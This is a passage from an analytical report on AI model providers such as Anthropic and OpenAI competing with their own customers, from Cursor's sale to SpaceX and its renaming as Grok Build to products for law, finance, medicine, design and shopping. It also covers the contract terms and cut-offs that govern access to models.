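### Cursor's response

Cursor first tried to pass the cost on to users. In June 2025 it replaced the monthly allowance of requests on its $20 plan with $20 of model use, priced at the model providers' rates. Many users used this up sooner than they expected and got extra bills, and in July the company apologised and offered refunds. Cursor could absorb the cost of heavy users or charge them for it, but those it charged could move to Claude Code.

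Cursor also offered OpenAI's and Google's models alongside Claude, which gave programmers a choice that Claude Code didn't. This did little to improve Cursor's margin, because OpenAI and Google also charged by the token and had their own coding tools.

By 2026, Cursor's gross margin was about −20%, according to Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*. At $4 billion of revenue, that is a loss of about $800 million a year before salaries or research. Sacra also says Cursor declared a state of emergency and made its own model the priority.

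Cursor had already begun to train models under the name Composer. It built Composer 2.5 by training one of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi models further for programming. This is much cheaper than training a model from scratch, and Cursor's records of programmers' edits are suitable data for it.

In July 2026 it added a larger model, Grok 4.5. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which had absorbed his AI developer, xAI, in February, trained the model alongside Cursor, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports. Musk described it as comparable to Anthropic's Opus but faster and cheaper.

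Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Cursor's documentation, lists prices for Grok 4.5 of $2 to $4 per million input tokens and $6 to $18 per million output tokens. At those rates, the new input and the output in the example above would cost $0.72 to $1.80, compared with $3.84 for Fable 5.2. Cursor's plans also included a separate usage allowance for "first-party" models, which covered Grok 4.5, Composer 2.5 and an automatic setting. Programmers who wanted to get the most out of their monthly fee therefore had a reason to use something other than Claude.

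### The sale to SpaceX

Training a leading model takes far more computing power than Cursor had. In April 2026, SpaceX agreed to develop coding models with Cursor. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that SpaceX said it would either pay $10 billion for the collaboration or buy the company by the end of the year. On 16 June, a few days after listing its shares, SpaceX announced that it would buy Cursor for $60 billion in stock. Cursor (2026) says the sale closed on 14 August.

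According to Sacra, the deal gave Cursor access to computing clusters with more than 700,000 AI chips coming online, and an owner that could finance its losses. In return, SpaceX got a popular product and a very large record of how programmers edit code, which it needed to make Grok competitive. The price was about 15 times Cursor's annualised revenue.

SpaceX did not buy Cursor at a distressed price. According to SiliconANGLE, Cursor had been seeking new investment at a valuation of more than $50 billion before the partnership. Its backers had put in a little over $3 billion since its launch. The sale was a very good result for a start-up whose main supplier had entered its market, and other founders may well take it as a reason to build. But SpaceX was a model provider without a strong coding tool, competing with Anthropic and OpenAI, which each had one. Few such buyers exist, and they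 have little reason to pay billions for a much smaller coding tool.

Two weeks after the sale, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says OpenAI could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, and cites earlier breaches by Musk's companies. OpenAI had also spent the year in court against Musk, and its Codex competes with Cursor. On 12 November, it extended the deadline. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a new agreement on 2 December, which keeps its models in the product with stronger protections on how SpaceX may use their output.

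Anthropic kept supplying Claude to Cursor throughout, although it had cut off Windsurf in 2025 when OpenAI was about to buy it. The research company IDC (2026) suggests Anthropic's need for computing power as a plausible reason. Anthropic rents capacity in SpaceX's data centres, and *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) lists reported deals with Anthropic among the sources of SpaceX's $7.6 billion of AI revenue in the third quarter. SpaceX is therefore Anthropic's supplier, customer and competitor. Because each company could hurt the other, Cursor's access to Claude may be better protected than it would be by a promise.

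On 30 November SpaceX renamed Cursor to Grok Build. According to Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), the product keeps the agent harness that made Cursor popular, and the same harness now runs SpaceX's terminal tool. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) notes that the terminal tool supports models from Anthropic and Google as well as several open-weight models.

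Programmers can therefore still use Claude in what used to be Cursor. The share of work that goes to Claude isn't public, but it has probably fallen. The owner now earns more when a programmer chooses Grok. It can put Grok first in the menu, include more of it in each plan and send automatic requests to it.

### Codex, Copilot and Replit

OpenAI's Codex shows how quickly a provider's own coding tool can lose users to a rival. Within a few months, Rippling's engineers switched from mainly using Anthropic's models to mainly using OpenAI's. A coding tool keeps little that a programmer can't take elsewhere, since the code sits in the customer's own files. This makes coding tools a weak example for supporters of entry, who expect applications to keep customers better than model access does. According to 凤凰网, Grok Build can even import a user's Claude Code settings and continue a conversation that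 began in Claude Code or Codex.

GitHub Copilot has had an easier time than Cursor. It still held about a quarter of the market a year after Claude Code appeared, and it offers Claude as well as OpenAI's models. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, already sells to nearly every large company, and can afford to lose money on Copilot for years. Very few application firms have that kind of support, and those that do have much less to fear when a provider enters their market.

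Replit, by contrast, is still an independent company. Many of its users can't program, so it sells them a place to build and run an application, which Claude Code's terminal window didn't provide. It also charges more for requests that take its agent more work, so heavy users pay for more of what they use. Moving to OpenAI got Replit a lower price but not a safer supplier, since OpenAI is also a competitor.

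### What Anthropic gained and lost

Judged by revenue alone, Claude Code has been very successful for Anthropic. In February 2026, a year after its preview, it accounted for about 18% of the company's annualised revenue. It also gave Anthropic direct contact with programmers and a record of where its models fail.

Some of that revenue replaced sales to Cursor. While Cursor was spending $1.20 for each dollar it collected, its investors were in effect paying part of its customers' bills for Claude, so a customer who left for Claude Code could even have reduced Anthropic's revenue. Suppose a user paid Cursor $100 a month, and Cursor spent $120 to serve them, including $90 on Claude. If the user paid Anthropic $100 instead, Anthropic would gain only $10. If Cursor had spent all $120 on Claude, Anthropic would lose $20.

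Still, Cursor's revenue multiplied over the same period, so most of Claude Code's growth can't have come from customers Cursor already had. Cursor's spending on Claude probably also rose for much of that time.

Anthropic's prospectus doesn't settle this. Cursor may be one of the two large customers whose share of Anthropic's revenue fell below 10% in 2026, but 10% of its revenue for the first nine months was $3.3 billion. If Cursor's annualised revenue averaged $3.5 billion over that period, Cursor collected about $2.6 billion and spent about $3.1 billion on delivering its service. Its share would have fallen below 10% even if all of that spending had gone to Anthropic.

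The greater harm to Anthropic may come later, because Cursor, which once depended on Claude, now belongs to SpaceX, a competing provider that is using Cursor's data to train Grok. Claude Code's low subscription price made Cursor's losses harder to fix and so probably hastened the sale. But Cursor might not have stayed a loyal customer even without competition from Claude Code. Intercom replaced Claude with its own model even though Anthropic had not entered its market, and Cursor had a far larger bill to reduce. SpaceX would have wanted a coding product in any case.

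On balance, Anthropic was probably right to enter. OpenAI was going to sell a coding agent whatever Anthropic did. If Anthropic had sold only access to its models, programmers would have moved to Codex while its largest customers trained their own models. The competition also gave programmers several strong tools to choose from and subscriptions that cost much less than the same usage at list prices.

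### Why coding may be untypical

A model provider employs many software engineers, the people its coding tool is for. An engineer at Anthropic who finds a fault in Claude Code can report it to a colleague or fix it the same afternoon. Anthropic does not employ insurance underwriters in comparable numbers, so if it builds a tool for them, it has to learn about the tool's faults from people outside the company.

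Software can also check code. To train a coding model, a provider can take a program with a known bug, have the model attempt thousands of repairs, and run the program's tests to see which repairs work. No person has to read the failures. By contrast, if a lawyer needed an hour to judge each revised contract, scoring 10,000 attempts would take 10,000 hours. Tests miss some problems, such as code that works today but will be impossible to maintain, yet they are good enough to improve a model rapidly.

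Coding tools are also easier to adopt. A programmer can install one in minutes, run it on files already on the computer, and undo a bad change with one command. A hospital must first check privacy rules and connect the tool to patient records, and a doctor can't undo a wrong dose. These obstacles slow model providers and protect the application firms that have already dealt with them.

Of everything in the coding case, the price problem may be the most likely to recur in other industries. It affects coding most because tokens are so much of a coding tool's cost, but Harvey's gross margin also turned negative when its lawyers began to use more tokens. As legal and financial agents take on longer tasks, the firms that sell them could face Cursor's choice of charging by use, training a model, or finding an owner that has one.

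## Law, finance, medicine, design and shopping

Anthropic and OpenAI made programming tools for people much like their own engineers. They have since entered markets where few of their staff could do the customer's job, usually by adding a light product to their general assistants. Most of the public evidence about these newer products is share prices and valuations, which measure what investors expect. A fall in a company's shares therefore doesn't mean its customers have left.

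### Anthropic's first legal plugin

On 30 January 2026 Anthropic released 11 free plugins for Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work. They covered jobs such as sales, finance, data analysis and legal review, according to Axios' *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins* (2026). The legal plugin is for in-house lawyers. Anthropic's *Legal* lists five commands: review a contract, sort incoming confidentiality agreements, look up existing agreements with a supplier, write a briefing and draft a standard reply.

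Anthropic's *Legal Productivity Plugin* describes a plugin made of text files that anyone can open and edit. A company using it adds a "playbook" of the terms it normally accepts. In the sample playbook, the standard limit on each side's liability is 12 months of fees, anything from 6 to 24 months is acceptable, and a contract with no limit goes to a senior lawyer. Claude would therefore accept a limit of $150,000 on a contract worth $100,000 a year, but would flag a contract with no limit and suggest new wording.

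The plugin comes with no database of court judgments, and its sample terms reflect American law. Anthropic tells users to have a licensed lawyer check the results.

People who run legal departments disagreed about how much money it would save. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026), Mark Allen of the property company Zillow pointed out that many large companies already pay for a general assistant, and said some specialised products amount to "glorified prompts". Sheena Ferrari, who used to run legal operations at Snap and Fitbit, said she would have to hire someone to set the plugin up, and that specialised products connect better to other legal software. (The article comes from Bloomberg Law, which sells competing tools.)

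Suppose the extra employee costs $150,000 a year, the company already has Claude, and a specialised product costs $1,200 per lawyer per month. A department with 10 lawyers pays $144,000 a year, so it would save nothing by switching. A department with 50 lawyers pays $720,000 and could save $570,000. If the plugin does the job as well, it is a bigger threat to companies that sell to large legal departments than to those that sell to small ones.

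### The fall in February and the recovery

Shares in legal publishers fell on 3 February, four days after the launch. ComplexDiscovery's *Market Reaction or Overreaction?* (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters fell by as much as 18% and RELX, which owns LexisNexis, by 14%. It was RELX's worst day since 1988, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Legal AI Tool Debut Hits European Data Company Shares* (2026). Shares in companies that sell little to lawyers fell too. Canadian Lawyer's *Anthropic legal tool jolts share price of global legal data leaders* reports that the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), which sells financial data, fell by 8.5% and the accounting-software company Sage by 5.5%.

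Legal professionals bring in about 43% of Thomson Reuters' revenue. If they account for the same share of its value, and investors expected no harm to its other businesses, a fall of 17% meant investors expected the legal business to lose about 40% of its value. A few text files could hardly do that much damage, so investors were probably reacting to what Anthropic might build next.

The decline also began before the plugin. Marchese (2026) notes in *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* that Thomson Reuters' shares had lost nearly half their value in 52 weeks. An analyst cited in the article attributed this partly to investors moving money into computing companies and partly to fears that AI would reduce the need for software licences.

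Marchese thought the plugin threatened Thomson Reuters' workflow software more than its legal database. Artificial Lawyer's *Claude Crash Impact on Thomson Reuters + LexisNexis is Irrational* (2026) called the sell-off in the publishers' shares irrational. The site's founder, Richard Tromans, thought that makers of basic contract-review tools had more to fear, but most of those companies are private, so investors had no shares in them to sell.

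The table compares share prices during the decline with those in the autumn. The RELX figures come from its share buyback notices, RELX (2026) for February and RELX's *Transaction in Own Shares* (2026) for October. The November price for Thomson Reuters comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Thomson Reuters Surges 6.4% in a Single Session to $118.78* (2026) and was recorded in the middle of an unusually good day for the stock.

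| | Thomson Reuters | RELX |
|---|---|---|
| Price during the fall on 3 February | $90.06 | 2,145p |
| Price in autumn 2026 | $118.78 (4 November) | about 2,930p (19–21 October) |
| Difference | +32% | +37% |
| Growth in legal revenue in 2026 | 9% (third quarter) | 10% (first nine months) |

Both prices were higher than they had been just before the fall or early that day. eWeek reports that RELX had lost half its value in the year to February, so it was still well below its price at the start of 2025. Both companies have been buying back shares, which can raise the price without any new sales. RELX bought back almost 5% of its shares between January and late October.

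Sales are better evidence about customers. Thomson Reuters (2026) reports that revenue from legal professionals rose from $721 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $788 million a year later. In *Relx defies AI disruption fears as growth holds firm*, Koopman (2026) reports that RELX's legal business grew faster than the company as a whole, but adds that the longer-term threat from AI is still untested. But 88% of Thomson Reuters' revenue is recurring, and a subscriber who has decided to leave may keep paying until the contract ends. Law firms are also spending more on AI overall, so a publisher could lose market share to Anthropic and still grow.

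By November investors were also worried about the rising cost of AI, which can hurt a publisher even if no customer leaves. BNN Bloomberg's *Thomson Reuters unveils US$500 million share buyback plan* (2026) attributed pressure on the company's shares to this cost.

### Publishers that work with Claude

Both publishers responded to the plugin by working with Anthropic. On 24 February LexisNexis put the plugin inside Protégé, its AI product, so that Claude's contract skills would draw on LexisNexis's data. On the same day, Thomson Reuters' chief executive spoke at an Anthropic event that also featured the rebuilt CoCounsel. Thomson Reuters' shares then rose 11% and RELX's 5.5%, the Law Gazette reports.

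Thomson Reuters followed in May with the link between CoCounsel and Claude. Fortune (2026) points out that this makes the company both a partner and a competitor of Anthropic. It may also become a rival supplier of models, because it has developed its own, Thomson LLM, and is discussing commercial uses of it with customers.

Anthropic's May release for lawyers went much further than the plugin that had caused the panic. Its 12 plugins cover separate areas of practice, such as employment law and litigation, and each starts with questions about how the user's team works. Anthropic also connected Claude to e-discovery software, which lawyers use to search documents for evidence in a lawsuit. According to ComplexDiscovery, the makers of that software face the greatest pressure, because they sell AI features for the same searches. If lawyers start working mainly in Claude, these companies could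 end up selling little more than storage.

Some law firms now deal with Anthropic directly. Freshfields, a large London-based firm, announced an agreement in April, two days after a webinar on Claude for lawyers that drew some 20,000 people, according to the Law Gazette. *Claude For Legal Launches, May Reshape the Legal Tech World*, from Artificial Lawyer, describes Freshfields as having "gone all-in with Claude". A firm can still buy Claude and keep its other tools, just as some firms pay for both Harvey and Legora.

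### Harvey as customer, partner and rival

Harvey buys Anthropic's models, finds clients through its marketplace and competes with its legal plugins. On 24 February, Harvey became available inside Claude. A lawyer can ask Claude for help with a merger, and Claude can pass the legal part to Harvey and show the answer in the same conversation. In Legal IT Insider's *From market meltdown to strategic realignment* (2026), Harvey's chief executive, Winston Weinberg, says companies will generally adopt Anthropic's products, so the integration gives them another way to reach Harvey.

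It also means that Claude may choose which product to use. If Anthropic's own plugin can answer a question, Claude may not need to call Harvey. A client whose lawyers rarely open Harvey itself may also question paying for so many seats. But if Harvey had refused to connect to Claude, a competitor such as Legora could have taken its place.

Investors still raised Harvey's valuation from $8 billion at the time of the February sell-off to $15.5 billion in September. This is hard to reconcile with the fall in Thomson Reuters' shares, because Harvey depends more on outside models and has no legal database like Westlaw. But Harvey was growing much faster, and a few enthusiastic investors can set a private company's valuation, while anyone can sell shares in a public one.

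Harvey has also reduced its dependence on Anthropic. Before the September funding round it introduced Tenet, an open-weight model it had trained further for legal work, and Ambrogi reports that Harvey will spend part of the new money on later versions. In the same month OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) advertised Harvey's use of OpenAI's model for drafting. OpenAI was an early investor in Harvey, so it also gains if Harvey does well.

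LawFuel's *Harvey Gets Harvey Specter. Legora Gets a Judge and a Law* (2026) suggests that the companies that own the models may hold the real power in the legal AI market. Even so, Harvey's co-founder says it serves 80% of the top 100 law firms. Scholars at the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession trace Harvey's appeal partly to early investment in security, such as keeping each client's files separate. They say they don't know whether a specialised legal product can hold its position as general models improve.

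### Finance

Anthropic makes two kinds of finance tools. The finance plugin from January is for accounting departments. Anthropic's *Finance* describes commands that prepare journal entries, compare a company's accounts with its bank records and produce papers for auditors. Anthropic's *Install financial services plugins for Cowork* describes a larger set for investment banks, stock analysts, private-equity firms and wealth managers. These plugins can value a company, draft a report on its latest results or prepare an adviser for a client meeting. In May 2026 Anthropic added ten ready-made agents for jobs such as drafting pitches and screening new clients.

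These tools compete with accounting software and with the products that data companies build around their own figures, but they also rely on those figures. The financial-services tools can connect to Morningstar, FactSet, Moody's and others, though the user may need a separate subscription to each. LSEG and S&P Global built plugins for these tools, although LSEG's shares had fallen on 3 February.

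To use invented figures, a bank might pay a data company $20,000 a year per analyst: $12,000 for the data and $8,000 for software to search and chart it. If the analysts start using Claude to make the charts, the bank may ask to pay only the $12,000. The data company would then keep the customer but lose 40% of the revenue from it. Its total sales could still rise if cheaper analysis led more people to buy the data.

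Users can check some financial tasks much more easily than others. If a company's books show $1 million in the bank and its statement shows $985,000, Claude has to find items that add up to exactly $15,000, and an accountant can check each one. A valuation is harder to check. Under a common formula, a business that will produce $100 million in cash next year is worth about $1.67 billion if cash grows by 2% a year forever and investors want an 8% return, but $2 billion if cash grows by 3%. Both calculations are correct, and nobody can yet know which growth rate is right. An investment bank that buys from a specialised company is partly paying for people who can defend such assumptions.

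### Medicine

OpenAI and Anthropic both launched health products in January 2026. OpenAI's ChatGPT Health lets members of the public connect their medical records and fitness apps to ChatGPT. OpenAI also introduced a version of ChatGPT for hospitals, and its first customers included Boston Children's Hospital and Cedars-Sinai. A few days later Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare, which connects Claude to billing codes, Medicare's coverage rules and medical research.

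OpenAI's hospital product gives doctors answers with references, so it competes with OpenEvidence, a medical search tool. OpenEvidence is free for verified American clinicians and earns most of its money from advertising, so OpenAI can't undercut it on price. But a hospital can connect ChatGPT to its own treatment guidelines and approve it for use with patients' records. Those advantages may matter more to its doctors than the price, since they don't pay it themselves.

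Two weeks after OpenAI's launch, investors valued OpenEvidence at $12 billion, twice as much as three months earlier. Thrive Capital, one of the two lead investors, also has a large stake in OpenAI and could profit whichever product doctors choose, so the valuation is weak evidence that OpenEvidence will win. Head-to-head tests of general models and OpenEvidence have given opposite results.

Abridge's most dangerous competitor may be Epic rather than OpenAI. Abridge sells software that listens to an appointment and drafts the doctor's notes, and OpenAI named it as an API customer when launching the hospital product. Epic, whose software holds the patient records at many American hospitals, announced its own note-writing tool, built with Microsoft, in August 2025. The tool can put the draft directly in the record the doctor already has open, and hospitals don't need to approve a new supplier.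 A promise by OpenAI to stay out of medicine would do little to protect Abridge from Epic.

Privacy law hasn't kept the model providers out of hospitals. HIPAA allows an outside company to handle patients' records if it accepts certain duties in a contract, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both willing to sign one. The harder problem is finding mistakes. A doctor who has just seen a patient can spot an error in a draft note within a minute or two, but may not learn for weeks that a suggested treatment was wrong. Note-writing is therefore a safer product for a newcomer to sell than treatment advice, but Abridge and Epic already compete in that market.

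### Design

Claude Design, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, turns a written description into slides, a one-page document or an app prototype. The launch had different effects on two design companies that already had close ties to Anthropic.

Figma makes software that teams use to design apps and websites. It was an Anthropic customer, as its tool for generating prototypes used Claude. Mike Krieger, a senior Anthropic executive, sat on Figma's board until a few days before the launch. Figma's shares fell by about 7% on the day of the launch. Directors see a company's confidential plans, so other application firms may now hesitate to give a supplier's executive a board seat.

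Canva sells simpler tools, mostly to people who aren't professional designers. It began letting Claude create and edit Canva designs in 2025, and users of Claude Design can send a draft to Canva to finish. This brings Canva new work as long as the drafts need finishing. As Claude gets better at making small corrections, fewer users will have a reason to open Canva.

Figma may be better protected than investors assumed when its shares fell. At a large company, designers and engineers comment on the same Figma file and reuse approved buttons and colours. A prototype that one person makes in Claude doesn't replace that. Anthropic is more likely to win people who need a prototype a few times a year, such as a product manager who would otherwise ask for a Figma account. Figma could lose many of these users even if it keeps all its designers.

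Design is also the market where users can most easily judge the work by eye. A user can see at once that a heading is too large and ask for a smaller one, without hiring an expert or waiting for a result. This makes Claude Design and its competitors equally easy to try.

### Checkout inside ChatGPT

OpenAI scaled back its attempt to sell goods inside ChatGPT. In September 2025 it launched Instant Checkout, which let American users buy from Etsy sellers without leaving the chat, and said more than a million shops using Shopify's software would follow. The sellers supplied the goods and paid OpenAI a fee on each sale.

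In March 2026 OpenAI said the first version of Instant Checkout had not been flexible enough. It said merchants would use their own checkouts and OpenAI would concentrate on helping people find products. Few Shopify merchants had started using Instant Checkout by then.

Walmart had tested both methods. Daniel Danker, one of its executives, told *Wired* that the share of shoppers who completed a purchase inside ChatGPT was only a third of the share who did so after clicking through to Walmart's website. A simple example with invented numbers shows why a shop would care more about this than about the fee. Suppose that 1,000 people consider a $50 product on which the shop earns $10:

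- If ChatGPT sends them to the shop's website and 30 buy, the shop earns $300.
- If they can buy only inside ChatGPT and 10 do so, the shop earns $100. A fee of 4% would take $20 of that.

Even without the fee, the shop would earn $200 less. OpenAI couldn't have made the offer attractive by cutting its price.

A shop's checkout has to check what is in stock, work out sales tax and delivery dates, apply loyalty discounts and combine several items into one order. When it launched, Instant Checkout could handle only one item at a time. A better language model would have helped little, because most of these tasks are done by ordinary software connected to each shop's own records. People may also prefer to give their card details to a shop they have used before.

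OpenAI's entry into checkout failed, but it still recommends products, which its models do well. It also began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, so it can earn money from shoppers without handling their orders. OpenAI had less at stake in shopping than Anthropic has in law. Most shops were not major buyers of its models, so entering their market put little of its revenue from selling model access at risk.

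### Sending engineers instead of software

The owners of the OpenAI Deployment Company, which places engineers with clients, can also bring it customers. The private-equity firm TPG led the investment, and the consultancies McKinsey and Capgemini took part. In the same month, May 2026, Anthropic announced a similar company with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. Anthropic's company is meant for medium-sized businesses, and press reports put its funding at about $1.5 billion.

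Private-equity firms can encourage the many businesses they own to use the same supplier. This gives a model provider a list of likely clients, so it doesn't have to win each one from scratch. But if Blackstone has invested in the service and also owns the client, the client's decision to buy is weaker evidence that the service is good.

The ventures compete most directly with consultancies, some of which are also partners. Accenture and Deloitte have trained many staff to use Claude and charge clients to install it. If a provider's venture takes work from a consultancy that has invested in it, the consultancy still gets a share of the venture's profits. Application firms usually have no such protection.

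A model provider's engineers can't replace many application firms by working for one client at a time. If a project takes five engineers six months, a team of 150 can complete 60 projects a year, while Harvey already has more than 3,000 customers. The engineers would be a greater threat to these firms if they could reuse their work. If the first claims-handling system for an insurer takes 30 months of engineers' time, and the tenth takes three because most of the code already exists, the provider has in effect built a product for insurers.

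The contract with the first client may prevent the provider from selling the product to others. An insurer that has explained how it decides difficult claims will not want its competitors to buy a product built on that knowledge. The insurer can insist on owning the code, though the provider's engineers will still remember what they learned.

### Why some markets are harder to enter

The table compares the five markets by features that affect how easily a provider can build for them.

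| Market | Who holds the private data | Legal constraints | What buyers want to trust | How users check the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | law firms and legal publishers | lawyers answer for their advice | confidentiality and sources | by reading it closely |
| Finance | data companies and the client | rules on accounts and investment advice | accurate figures | accounts easily, forecasts hardly at all |
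| Medicine | hospitals, often in Epic's software | privacy and medical-device rules | clinical evidence | notes quickly, treatments slowly |
| Design | the design team | few | consistent results | by looking |
| Shopping | the shops | tax and consumer law | payment and delivery | when the order arrives |

How easily customers can check a product's work doesn't predict its success very well. Shoppers soon know whether the right parcel has arrived, yet Instant Checkout struggled. Meanwhile, Anthropic reports that lawyers use Cowork more heavily than any other office profession. Ease of checking matters more to how much of a job customers will hand over. Lawyers can use Claude for a first draft because they will read the contract anyway.

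Regulation has also been a smaller obstacle than it might seem, because providers leave most of the responsibility with the professional. Anthropic tells users of its legal and finance plugins to have a qualified person check the results. This makes it easier for providers to enter these industries, but it also limits what they can sell. A company that wants to decide insurance claims without a person checking each one will need a supplier that accepts liability for mistakes.

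Private data seems to matter most, particularly whether its owner gains by sharing it. Morningstar still gets paid when analysts read its figures in Claude. Thomson Reuters has been more careful, letting Claude draw on its Westlaw database only through its own product, CoCounsel. A shop gains little by giving up its checkout, and Epic has a competing product to sell.

Companies that own data can therefore help a provider enter a market quickly, but they also decide how much of the market it gets. The most vulnerable application firms, such as makers of basic contract-review tools, have no data of their own and have customers who can easily leave. Most of these firms are private and publish no accounts, so they could lose many customers to Anthropic before anyone outside noticed.

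## Whether providers may cut off rival customers or learn from their data

An application firm that competes with its model provider could lose clients to it. The provider could also stop selling the firm models, sell it worse ones, or study how it uses them and copy its product. Providers' contracts prohibit some of this, but American competition law prohibits very little of it.

### What the contracts forbid

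Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all ban customers from using their models to train competing ones. Anthropic's ban is the broadest, because its *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers to "access the Services to build a competing product or service", and training a rival model is only one example. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement forbids using the output to develop "artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". The ban in Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) covers "models that compete with the Services". Neither OpenAI nor Google mentions competing applications in these clauses.

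Training a chat model on Claude's answers copies what Anthropic sells, while a company like Harvey that uses Claude to review contracts is using the API as intended. Anthropic's terms expressly let customers power their own products with Claude. But Anthropic now offers contract review too, and Brookings points out that Anthropic could treat any coding, legal or financial product as a banned competitor. It hasn't done this to Harvey, which it lists on its own marketplace.

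Application firms have begun to train models, which also makes the line between a model and a product less clear. If Harvey trained its Tenet model on drafts that lawyers had corrected, much of the wording might still be GPT's, so OpenAI could ask whether a legal model competes with ChatGPT.

Google restricts one industry for a different reason. Its API terms forbid using the models in clinical practice or to give medical advice, which shuts out many medical products whether or not they compete with Google's. (Customers who buy directly from Google's cloud service have separate terms.)

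For a small firm, the rules on ending the contract may matter more than any of these bans. Anthropic can end its standard contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, and it can suspend a customer it reasonably believes is building a competing product. OpenAI's agreement runs for a fixed term, which OpenAI can decline to renew. OpenAI can end it early if the customer becomes insolvent, closes, or commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it within 30 days, or if a service is likely to face an infringement claim that OpenAI has no practical way to avoid. Large customers can negotiate better terms.

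### The record of cut-offs

In early June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of the Claude capacity it sold directly to Windsurf, the coding tool that OpenAI was planning to buy. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) covered the cut as it happened, though Brookings' account suggests it came in April, when reports of OpenAI's interest first appeared. Windsurf said it had less than a week's notice and had been willing to pay for the capacity. It stopped offering the affected models to free users unless they supplied their own Anthropic accounts, and lowered the price of Google's Gemini to keep users.

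Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, gave OpenAI's plans as the main reason, calling it "odd" for Anthropic to supply Claude to a direct competitor. He also mentioned a shortage of computing power. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July. Google then hired Windsurf's chief executive, and Cognition, which makes a coding agent, bought most of what was left of the company. Windsurf's paying users got Claude back.

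Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude on 1 August 2025. OpenAI's engineers had connected Claude to internal tools and compared it with OpenAI's models on coding, writing and safety. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that Anthropic objected to OpenAI's use of Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5, but said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. OpenAI replied that it had been doing industry-standard benchmarking (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). The dispute was partly about when testing a rival's model becomes using it to improve your own.

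In January 2026, xAI's staff also lost access to Claude, which they had been using through Cursor to speed up their work. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses* quotes a memo in which xAI co-founder Tony Wu relayed Cursor's explanation that Anthropic was enforcing a new policy against "all its major competitors". Cursor kept its own access.

OpenAI's dispute with Cursor later that year followed a similar pattern. Shah and Kalia report for Reuters that OpenAI's contract gave it a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI said it distrusted SpaceX, but IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that withdrawing would also benefit OpenAI commercially by strengthening Codex. However, Cursor's chief executive said OpenAI accounted for only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, according to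 State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026), so OpenAI had little revenue to lose and little power to hurt Cursor.

In all four cases, the target was another model provider or a company that such a provider owned or planned to buy. None shows a provider cutting off an independent application firm just because their products competed. Brookings suspects that Anthropic cut off Windsurf partly to help Claude Code's sales. That is possible, but Anthropic kept supplying Cursor, which was a bigger threat to Claude Code.

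A provider can also leave access open but withdraw a favourable price. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked OpenCode, a free coding tool, from running on flat-rate Claude subscriptions. OpenCode had been sending requests that looked as if they came from Claude Code. Anthropic said such tools caused faults it couldn't diagnose, while many programmers thought the real reason was the gap between subscription and API prices. OpenCode's users could still buy Claude by the token, while Claude Code's users could still pay a flat rate. OpenCode's creator responded by working with OpenAI to let people use their Codex subscriptions in his tool.

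### Keeping the best model at home

A provider could hurt rivals more by selling them an inferior model than by cutting them off, because they might not notice. In August 2026 龙玥, summarising The Information, reported that some investors had warned application firms that Anthropic might reserve its most advanced technology for its own products. The article describes no case of this, and it gives two other reasons why providers might restrict their models.

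Safety is one reason a provider might limit customers' access to its models. The Trump administration pressed Anthropic and OpenAI to release some new models in stages, with the companies approving customers one by one. Anthropic also deliberately weakened its Fable models on cybersecurity tasks. A provider doesn't have to apply the same limits when it runs a model inside its own product, so a security start-up could be at a disadvantage even if the provider's only concern was misuse.

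The other is copying through distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of a better one. This is far cheaper than starting from nothing. Anthropic warns that the copy could inherit dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. Preventing such copying also protects Anthropic's sales, so it is hard to say whether safety or revenue matters more to the company.

The nearest thing to a confirmed case of degraded access came in June. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026) relays a report that when Anthropic released a model in Mythos, its most capable class, it said the model would perform worse for customers who used it to develop their own AI software or hardware. That would mainly affect rival model developers. It might also affect Intercom or Harvey when they train models, but there is no sign that it made Claude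 worse at reviewing contracts or answering customers.

The restrictions should differ by motive. A safety limit should apply to particular dangerous tasks, and a limit against copying should affect customers who train models. If the motive were to protect a legal product, Harvey would be unable to buy a model that Anthropic's legal plugins already used, but no such case is public. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, with extra safeguards in Fable, mainly for cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI said in August that it would not supply future models to Cursor, but in September it was advertising Harvey's use of GPT-6 Astra.

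A head start would be harder to detect than a permanent restriction, because outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a provider had spent the time testing the model for safety or preparing its own product. Anthropic earns over 80% of its revenue from models that are six months old or less, so if it spent three months building a legal product with a new model before selling access, the product would be ahead for a large part of the model's best-selling period.

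Withholding a model also means giving up sales of it. The lost revenue strongly deters Anthropic while it earns most of its money from customers who pay by use, but the deterrent would weaken if applications became its larger business.

### What a provider can see and use

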